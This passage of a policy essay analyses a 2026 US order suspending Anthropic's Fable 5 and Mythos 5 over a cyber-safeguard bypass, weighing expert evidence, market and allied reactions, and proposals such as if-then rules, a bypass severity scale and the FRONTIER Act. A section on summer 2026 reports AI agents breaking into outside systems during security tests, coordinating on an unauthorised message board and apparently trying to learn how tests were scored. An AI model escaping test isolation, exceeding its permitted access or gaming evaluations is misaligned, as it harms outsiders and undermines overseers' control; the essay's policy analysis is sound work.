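An order can be lawful but poorly justified, particularly where Congress has removed most review. Together, the philosophers and the judges support a more demanding standard. The official needs legal authority for the decision, which neither expertise nor concern about the danger supplies. An official who disputes a finding should name it and offer evidence of similar quality. One who accepts the finding but weighs the stakes differently should say roughly how much risk is too much, and apply the same limit to similar products. Secret evidence should go to people who have both clearance and the technical skill to challenge it.

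The *Pfizer* standard would not have been hard to meet for Fable 5. The public evidence on the other side was thin, so a few pages from the government's testers on what they had tried and what the model had done would have been comparable to it.

American and EU courts treat officials' uncertain predictions differently. Under *Baltimore Gas*, an American agency can successfully defend a reasoned guess at the frontiers of science, whereas *Pfizer* requires an EU institution that rejects its committee's view to give reasons of equal scientific quality. The European rule protects better against an official who is merely guessing, but the American rule works better when experts are also guessing about a new technology.

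They also disagree about who is entitled to the reasons for a decision. If the aim is to avoid mistakes, a review by cleared experts may be enough. But Estlund's question comes from the people who have to obey, and a secret review doesn't answer it. A company that loses its product, or a hospital that loses a tool, has to trust that somebody competent reviewed the decision.

Douglas shows that experts have to make value judgements even while they are counting tumours. This creates the hardest conflict, because the *Pfizer* court and Pielke both want experts to supply the facts and officials to supply the values. On Douglas's account, an official who thinks the testers demanded too much proof before calling a model dangerous may have a good reason to ask them to score it again, but the testers can feel pressured to produce a more alarming result. If the testers publish the scores under both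 standards, readers can see how much of the change came from the model's behaviour and how much from the official's caution.

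## What follows when decisions and expert assessment diverge?

The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force for 18 days. Within a week, people were confidently describing its effects on hackers, allies and the Chinese AI industry. Outsiders have since measured a few of these effects. The other claims are based on press reports of what people did, or are predictions that nobody has checked.

### Defenders and their tools

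In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who advises companies on security, said that companies with access to Mythos had lost a tool they were using to find flaws and try out new defences. She argued that the order shortened the time they had before attackers could make full use of such models. That second claim is a prediction, and nobody has published a count of the flaws that stayed open because of the order. The approved American organisations that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June had been without it for two weeks. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

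The fix that ended the dispute had a drawback that is easier to measure. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, reports results from before and after the fix in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Test | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering overall | about 65% | 54.8% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging from a system's monitoring data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
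| Professional office tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the decline was in debugging, which fits Anthropic's warning that the new filter would block more harmless coding requests. Other changes may have contributed, because Mercor compared two dates and did not test with the filter on and off. But a general decline would probably have shown up in the office tasks too. Even after the change, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on software engineering by 9.5 points.

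Other predictions were about the whole industry. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris wrote that the developers of every American model were now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, experts feared that developers would go further and remove abilities that defenders use. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has strong hacking abilities, with tightened safeguards. That release fits Moussouris's prediction better than the fear that developers would remove abilities.

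### Customers and Chinese rivals

Developers told The Information that the withdrawal of Fable 5 had hurt them because they had built products on it. Some were turning to open-weight models, which a government can't easily switch off. In Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Niels Provos, who has led security teams at Google and Stripe, said the policy was pushing companies towards cheap and capable Chinese models.

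The spending data show a smaller shift. Ramp, which manages spending for American businesses, tracks what its customers pay for AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI in July paid for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. But Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%, the largest gain of any company. If many American customers had left Anthropic because of the order, its share should have fallen. The data provide little information about foreign customers, who had more reason to leave.

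Price alone would explain much of the shift, even without the order. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, about 14 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Chinese companies already made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many developers' models, in the week the order came. The head of the software company Kong said that customers were moving because the flagship models were "too expensive", according to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026).

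Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, launched its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Zhipu could not have developed the model in a day, so the order affected its advertising and perhaps the launch date. The company told customers that frontier models could "suddenly become unavailable" and that it believed in a different path.

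When the Hong Kong exchange opened on Monday 15 June, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48%, and they closed about 33% higher. The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026) attributes the rise partly to the order, but around the same time JPMorgan raised its target for the shares from HK$950 to HK$1,400 and Bank of America began recommending them. Caixin's *智谱盘中一度涨近48% 新模型GLM-5.2已全量开放* (2026) notes that the launch of GLM-5.2 also came just before early investors became free to sell, so the company had a reason to want good news that week. The shares had already risen about tenfold since January, an average of nearly 60% a month.

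JPMorgan also downgraded MiniMax, another Chinese developer, which suggests it did not think the order had simply handed the market to China. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion a week later, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). Relatively few of its shares are available to trade, which exaggerates price movements, and Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asks whether investors were responding to a real change in technology or were caught up in a frenzy. Nobody can say how much of the share price was due to the order.

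### Allied governments

Foreign politicians responded within days. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions, including that of Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports a proposal in India for a fund of $5 billion a year. By Monday, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, had a paper ready, *Dependence Day?* (2026), which called for more European autonomy.

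Most of this was speeches and proposals, and some of the plans were older than the order. The European Commission announced its package for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, so the order can't have caused it. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission had not confirmed how to finance it, though the order may make the money easier to find.

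Some allies tried to keep their access to American AI. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, and that EU and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme without any commitment from Washington. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would replace one American supplier with another. Foreign customers then faced a second restriction in two weeks. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of its next model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

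The lack of published reasons probably caused some of the damage. If officials had published a finding about Fable 5, a Korean bank could have checked whether it applied to other models and planned accordingly. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would look at suppliers outside the US until Washington explained its criteria. That is also a prediction, but a government could easily test it by publishing the criteria.

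### What the government gained

The order's defenders can point to results. Anthropic strengthened its filter and promised earlier access to new models. It also said it would send the government its misuse reports before publishing them and have staff monitor the main channels for bypass reports around the clock. OpenAI gave the government a preview of GPT-5.6 before releasing it widely in July.

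Some of this cooperation would have happened without the shutdown, though nobody can know how much. Anthropic had worked with the government for about ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order of 2 June, and the two had tested models together for nearly two years. The government's gains came from its use of power and did not depend on a gap between the shutdown order and the evidence. A weekend's suspension with published findings might have produced the same promises.

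According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), developers also learned from the order that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little warning. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their time competing for political favours. Axios quotes an unnamed source who called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

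### The break-ins of summer 2026

A month after the order, AI agents harmed outsiders without a jailbreak or a malicious customer. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when about 700 of them took part in a seven-day attack on Hugging Face. Nolan reports that some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

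Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

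Experts had warned about this kind of risk. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued that developers' internal use of powerful models needed its own controls and oversight long before any release. Officials mostly left the matter to the companies, and so failed to act on a plausible warning. This is a relatively weak case of divergence, because officials did not reject a finding that a particular test was unsafe, and advice about oversight is partly a judgement about policy.

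Would the rules under discussion have helped?

| Rule or proposal | What it asked for | Would it have prevented the break-ins? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and the ability to shut a model down | Probably not, because the known harm was far smaller and a shutdown helps only once someone notices |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents | Only if the developer had set itself strict rules for isolating tests and had checked that they worked |
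| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary early access and a classified test of hacking ability | No, because it governs neither the developer's own tests nor their isolation |
| Casper and colleagues' 15 objectives | Documents on risks, security and shutdown procedures | Perhaps, if a reader had spotted a weakness in time |
| Stix and colleagues' proposals | Controls and oversight for internal use | More likely than the others, depending on the details |

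SB 53 might not have required a report, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A rule that hacking tests must be cut off from the internet would have worked only if someone had tried to get out of the test environment before the models did. Anthropic thought its tests were isolated, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too, so both companies might have certified in good faith that they complied. Moussouris wrote that government evaluators as well as companies need to be able to contain and monitor these models, and to tell the people affected when one escapes. This matters for any government that wants more testing, because more tests of hacking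 ability mean more chances of an escape.

Officials responded more slowly to the break-ins than they had to the bypass in June. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 a day after officials heard about the bypass, which has not been shown to have harmed anyone. After the break-ins, the administration waited until late September to announce an accord under which companies police themselves. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on subjects including safety incidents and safeguards. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If the court agrees, developers will learn what care the law expected of them.

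### Do people now keep quiet about flaws?

Within a day of Amazon's chief executive mentioning a bypass to officials, the government shut down a product made by a company Amazon partly owned. This gives anyone who finds another bypass a reason to tell only the developer or no one at all.

There is little evidence that this has happened. An anonymous lawyer told Bloomberg Government that developers might stop volunteering for government tests if the results could lead to such drastic action, but most of what has happened since suggests the opposite. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, where researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5. The White House launched a clearinghouse for software flaws in July. Both companies published accounts of their models' break-ins, and six developers signed the September accord.

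None of this rules out a chilling effect, because nobody can count the reports that people decided not to make. The HackerOne programme began after the order, so its submissions cannot be compared with an earlier figure. Companies may also cooperate formally while telling officials less. Anthropic would have found it hard to avoid disclosing the break-ins, because outsiders had suffered them. A company can more easily keep quiet about a flaw in its own model that outsiders have not noticed. The subpoenas and the lawsuit add to the incentive to stay silent, even if both are justified.

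Developers may also become less willing to warn about their own products. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that some observers thought Anthropic bore considerable responsibility for its predicament because it had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI. Officials might have been less alarmed if Anthropic had not said as much about Mythos.

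### Public trust and compliance

Research on trust comes mostly from public health. The best experiment on official secrecy is *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021). More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a vaccine that were either vague and reassuring or open about its good or bad features. People who read about the bad features were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and strengthened conspiracy beliefs. A government that hides awkward evidence may therefore lose trust without gaining compliance. The experiment did not test what happens when officials overrule evidence.

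Polls address that question more directly but can't establish causes. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that 63% of adults trusted the CDC for reliable information on vaccines in September 2023. The figure was 57% in July 2025, a month after Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, and 50% that September. The decline was concentrated among Democrats, so part of it may reflect who was in power. It also began before the dismissals.

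The public does seem to want experts involved. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a small majority (52%) thought scientists should be more involved in making policy. People can hold that view without wanting officials to obey scientists.

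These studies are about the public, but in AI those who must comply are mostly a few companies. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked, whether or not it trusted the government's judgement. Fear can produce compliance quickly, but it works less well for getting candid information, which officials need from the same companies.

### What experts do next

Experts who think officials have got the evidence wrong can protest, leave, sue or set up an alternative. The security specialists protested, and nearly 150 eventually signed Alex Stamos's letter. The government withdrew the order about two weeks later, after negotiating with Anthropic, but nothing public shows that the letter influenced the decision.

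Resigning attracts more attention, and the government loses the knowledge of those who leave. In August 2025 the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who said she had refused to approve the new vaccine committee's advice in advance. Several senior scientists at the agency resigned in protest. The public could see from their departures that something was wrong, but fewer people remained inside who could argue with the next decision. In June 2026 Axios raised a similar concern about how much cybersecurity talent remained in the administration after several departures from the White House, though it did not report that those people had left over Fable 5.

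Lawsuits are slower, and they can become pointless if the government reverses its decision. The order on Fable 5, for example, ended a week after Legion LegalTech sued. Lawsuits work better for obtaining documents, though the first 132 pages Protect Democracy received were mostly blacked out.

Vaccine experts have gone furthest in building alternatives to official advice. After Kennedy replaced the committee, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccination schedule, and a project at the University of Minnesota reviewed the evidence independently. The main trade association of American health insurers said its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, the vaccines recommended before September 2025, so parents could follow the older advice without paying for the vaccines themselves. But families now had to choose between two sets of official-looking advice.

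In AI, the closest equivalent is the scale for rating bypasses that Anthropic and its partners are drafting. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the bypass in June would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same tasks. It might score higher on ease of use. Someone then has to decide how to combine the scores, and averaging them could produce a quite different rating from giving the first criterion the most weight.

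The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would rate. Officials who did not accept Anthropic's word in June would have little reason to accept its score, unless outside testers could work out the score themselves.

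## How can decisions be tied to evidence and still be made in time?

Most proposals for easing the evidence dilemma involve doing some of the work before an emergency, while there is still time to argue about which tests to use, who should run them and what officials may do in the meantime.

### An if-then rule written out

Developers' safety frameworks already tie some findings to precautions, but the developer usually writes the rule, runs the test and judges the result. An article in *Science* recommended if-then rules to governments but did not spell one out. A rule for safeguard bypasses could look like this, with invented figures.

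| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | A bypass lets customers use a released model for hacking that no other widely available model can do |
| Test | Outside testers give the bypassed model and its best widely available rival the same budget and the same 20 programs, each with a serious flaw that is not publicly known |
| Threshold | The bypassed model exploits at least 5 more of the flaws than the rival |
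| Response above the threshold | The developer limits the model to verified customers until testers can no longer make the bypass work |
| Response below the threshold | Officials lift all restrictions within a day |
| Until the result arrives | The developer limits the model to verified customers for 7 days, or 14 if the testers explain in writing what they still have to test |
| Renewal | Testers replace the programs and reconsider the choice of rival every three months |

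The test would sometimes give the wrong result by chance. Suppose the bypass adds nothing, and each model has a 30% chance of exploiting each flaw. The bypassed model would still exploit at least 5 more flaws than the other about 6% of the time. If the bypass doubled the model's success rate to 60%, the test would miss this about 30% of the time. With 80 programs and a threshold of 16, false alarms would fall below 1% and misses to about 8%. But the testers would then have to keep 80 serious flaws secret, leaving everyone who uses those programs exposed. They could plant flaws in new code instead, as Amazon's researchers did, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

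Both developers and officials can game such a rule. A developer that learns which programs the testers use can train its filters to block the bypass on those programs and leave it working on others. An official who wants the model offline can choose a weak rival for the comparison. Keeping the programs secret and letting the testers choose the rival would make both harder.

The rule can also go out of date, because testers' programs get repaired and better models arrive. In comments on California's draft report, LawAI, a legal research institute, accepted that crossing a numerical threshold rarely marks a change in kind. It pointed out that governments use such thresholds in every other field and manage, provided they update them. My invented threshold of 5 flaws has no deeper justification than a speed limit of 50, and officials would need to revise it as they learned how often it led to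 wrong decisions.

### Scoring a bypass

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale would give companies and governments a common way to describe a bypass. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score the four features described earlier, which Anthropic calls capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

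The assessors add up the scores to get a level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the bypass CJS-0. Otherwise they may raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

Adding the scores treats different dangers as equal. If each score runs from 0 to 4, a bypass with scores of 1, 3, 4 and 4 and one with scores of 4, 4, 2 and 2 both total 12. The first gives attackers only a little help but is easy to find and use, while the second gives experts a lot of help but takes more work. A government might reasonably worry much more about the second.

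The score also depends on when someone assigns it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been rated serious. The same behaviour today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is sensible for a single flaw, but if several companies release models that are good at hacking, each company's bypasses will add less to what attackers can already do. Scores will then fall even though the total danger is increasing.

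The ban on lowering a level limits how far Anthropic and its partners could favour their own products, but capability gain matters most, and whoever chooses the comparison tools has a lot of influence over it. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft, and there is no public sign that a government has adopted it. A government that did would still need an if-then rule to decide what to do about a CJS-3.

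### Who does the testing

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the classified hacking benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created. The centres are non-governmental organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that do research for a government agency under long-term agreements. These agreements restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff. The Federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time and resources.

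The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department would choose them, and they would check the standard of the NSA, which is part of that department. In June 2026 the department was also fighting Anthropic in court. A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, recommends a new research centre for the Commerce Department. The centre could compete with companies for staff more easily than a government office can. It would have avoided the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but its sponsor, the Commerce Department, issued the order on Fable 5.

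The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could then no longer choose the most lenient auditor, and auditors would not lose their next contract for writing a harsh report. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. However, the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected bad results might not take part.

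In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology questions whether the US needs a new market of auditors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent. Even the larger budget IFP recommends for the federal testing institute would be small compared with the industry's spending. IFP also wants the institute to advise senior officials directly.

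States have adopted less ambitious rules. According to CSIS, the strictest state bills have failed, while those that resemble what companies already do have become law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline gets information to officials faster than SB 53 does, but the information still comes from the developer.

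Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028. A yearly audit can show whether a company has a working procedure for handling bypass reports, but it comes too late to help an official who has just heard about a bypass. Its value also depends on what the auditor checks. In June, OpenAI proposed similar audits for the whole country. Khan objected that they would test whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports left something out.

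The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a way to prompt an investigation. It sets up a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, have the developer restrict or withdraw it. But the Commission selects the panel's members, and it doesn't have to act on an alert.

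The panel also has to learn about a problem before it can raise it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, perhaps because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. Outside testers may provide some of the missing information. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models give external evaluators free access, but Fortune (2026) points out that the Act does not explicitly require audits of how companies evaluate their models.

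### Emergency orders that expire

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary shut down a model quickly but would make the order hard to prolong, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would expire after 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a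 fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk that people will use a model to build a weapon counts only if the model provides help that is "not otherwise publicly available", so marginal risk is part of the legal test.

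The Secretary can avoid the bill's duty to produce technical evidence by never publishing methods for a technical assessment. The bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) requires the Secretary to prepare an assessment before making a finding only if the Secretary has already published methods for one. The Secretary must consult a new official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, but may overrule that official's advice.

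Secret evidence needs further safeguards. A judge can check whether an order gives reasons, but may not be able to tell whether a classified hacking test was sound. Experts with clearance who did not run the test could assess it, and the research centres already employ such people. Khan warns that the government has no usable arrangements for sharing classified intelligence with model evaluators, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence. An official could show the evidence to three or four cleared specialists within days only if someone had chosen them and arranged their access in advance.

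The bill would also override parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. If Congress cancels state rules before the federal testing methods exist, developers may face neither for a while. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

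### Amodei's proposals and the reply

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier AI to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before carrying passengers. Outside testers would examine each powerful model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only if the testers' assessment showed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

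A detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same day offers legislators several ways to limit the regulator. They could let it act only on listed violations rather than on its own opinion of the risk. These could be violations such as a missing evaluation, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or an outside finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. Legislators could also make the regulator go to court for each remedy and require it to hold all models of equal ability to the same standard.

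These limits would make it hard for officials to punish a company they disliked. But they would also give evaluators a lot of power, and Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. Developers who can choose their own evaluators will be tempted to pick the most lenient. The framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in important cases.

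Amodei's proposals became stricter after the summer's break-ins. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) asked companies to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, as some banks do with supervisors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded outside evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace of progress. Under that law, the government could block risky training as well as releases, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A waiting period is easy to check because it depends on dates, but it would delay a safe model as long as a dangerous one.

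The November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted such accusations in June. Sacks had already told Amodei in September that frontier companies could slow down without asking anyone's permission (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", because it covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

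Sacks is right that computing power gets cheaper, so more companies will pass any fixed computing threshold. But Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the October bill kept that condition, most startups would stay exempt for years. The concern is stronger for companies about to become large. Khan compares the cost of audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a growing company reaches just as it starts to compete with the leaders.

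The September objection is weaker. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and competitors may need the government's help to legally agree to slow down together. Anthropic could benefit from a law that binds everyone and still be right that the law is necessary. Whether it is trying to capture its regulator depends on details such as who picks the evaluator and who pays.

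The politics of AI legislation may soon change. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have called for an AI bill and that their party will take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

### The June order under each design

Suppose these arrangements had existed when officials heard about Amazon's bypass on 11 June. The last column assumes that weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked, as the public evidence suggests.

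| Design | On the first day | By the end of the first week | Before the restriction ends | Different outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The if-then rule above | Anthropic limits Fable 5 to verified customers, and testers start work | Testers report how Fable 5 compares with its best rival | A result below the threshold | Yes. Fable 5 returns to everyone around 20 June, and Mythos 5 stays online |
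| Severity scale | Anthropic and officials each score the bypass | Outside testers check the scores | A score below an agreed level | Only if officials had agreed beforehand to follow the score |
| Cleared research centre | The centre gets the model, the bypass and Amazon's report | It reports whether the bypass reaches the most dangerous abilities | It tests the new filter | Perhaps, because officials could still ignore the report |
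| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary states a basis, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would meet them | Anthropic can seek a hearing | Anthropic meets the conditions, or the risk passes | Probably a shorter order, or none |
| Anthropic's framework, with its strictest limits | The agency needs a listed violation and a lawsuit | A court considers any emergency request | Anthropic corrects the violation, or the court rejects the request | Yes. The agency probably has no grounds to act |

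Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, Lutnick would have had to explain how a bypass that found a few simple flaws could contribute to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and why attackers could not get the same help from GPT-5.5. At a hearing, Anthropic could have presented its comparisons with other models, and officials would have had to respond to them. The Act's time limit would not have mattered, since a provisional order could last 45 days and the real one lasted 18.

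But officials might have avoided the Act. It would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A Secretary could argue that these are different risks and keep using export controls. To prevent that, Congress would have to apply the same duties to any federal order that takes a model off the market.

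A new testing body alone would not have solved the problem. The Commerce Department already had CAISI, which could have compared Fable 5 with its rivals that weekend, but officials did not have to ask for its opinion or publish it. A rule could have required them to obtain a written assessment from their own testers within a week and, as the EU court required in *Pfizer*, to explain any disagreement with it. This would have added almost no burden and would have shown whether the order followed expert advice.

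New York's reporting rule and the Illinois audits would have changed little. Officials learned about the bypass within days of the release but had no agreed way to judge it.

### If the danger is real and the test is slow

Now suppose the bypass does unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities, but testers need a month to establish this. The most important part of each design is then the default, meaning what happens to the model until the testers have an answer.

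This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how long an official should hold a model back. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the bypass is dangerous. If it is, each day of open access does 30 units of harm on average. Each day of restriction does 2 units of harm whether or not the bypass is dangerous. Restriction is therefore worthwhile as long as the probability of danger is above 2/30, or about 6.7%. Suppose also that each week of testing has a 50% chance of finding the danger if it exists. After one week without a finding, the probability falls to about 11%, so the restriction should continue. After two weeks, it falls to about 5.9%, and the official should lift the restriction.

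That would still be a mistake in some cases, because two weeks of testing would miss a quarter of the dangerous bypasses. Longer testing would catch more, but on these figures extending the restriction would do more harm than it prevented. If an attack could do 300 units of harm a day, the threshold would fall to about 0.7%, and the official should wait until the sixth week.

The designs handle this case differently. My if-then rule would restrict the model from the first day, but the restriction would lapse after 14 days, too early for a test that takes a month. The severity scale would give no reliable level, because nobody would yet know the capability gain. The FRONTIER Act would do better, since the Secretary could act on a preliminary determination and would have 45 days before the order expired. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework, the agency might have no grounds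 to act until an outside evaluator confirmed the danger, unless legislators also allowed provisional orders.

OpenAI and Anthropic proposed opposite defaults for when testing of an unreleased model isn't finished in time. OpenAI's plan would make developers submit each frontier model for federal testing, but the testers could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline. Developers would then gain from slow testing, and if the testing institute were underfunded, every model could be released without completed tests. Anthropic's framework treats giving an evaluator too little time as a violation, so the agency could seek to stop further releases until the evaluator had finished. That protects the public better, but a slow or hostile evaluator could keep a safe model off the market.

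Much of the delay comes from building tests, which governments can do in advance. UK AISI took five months to build the cyber range Zero Energy. If testers started building a new range only when an emergency began, a provisional and a final order under the FRONTIER Act, which together last 135 days, would both expire before the range was ready. Governments would have to pay for spare ranges even in years when nobody used them, and replace them often as models improved.
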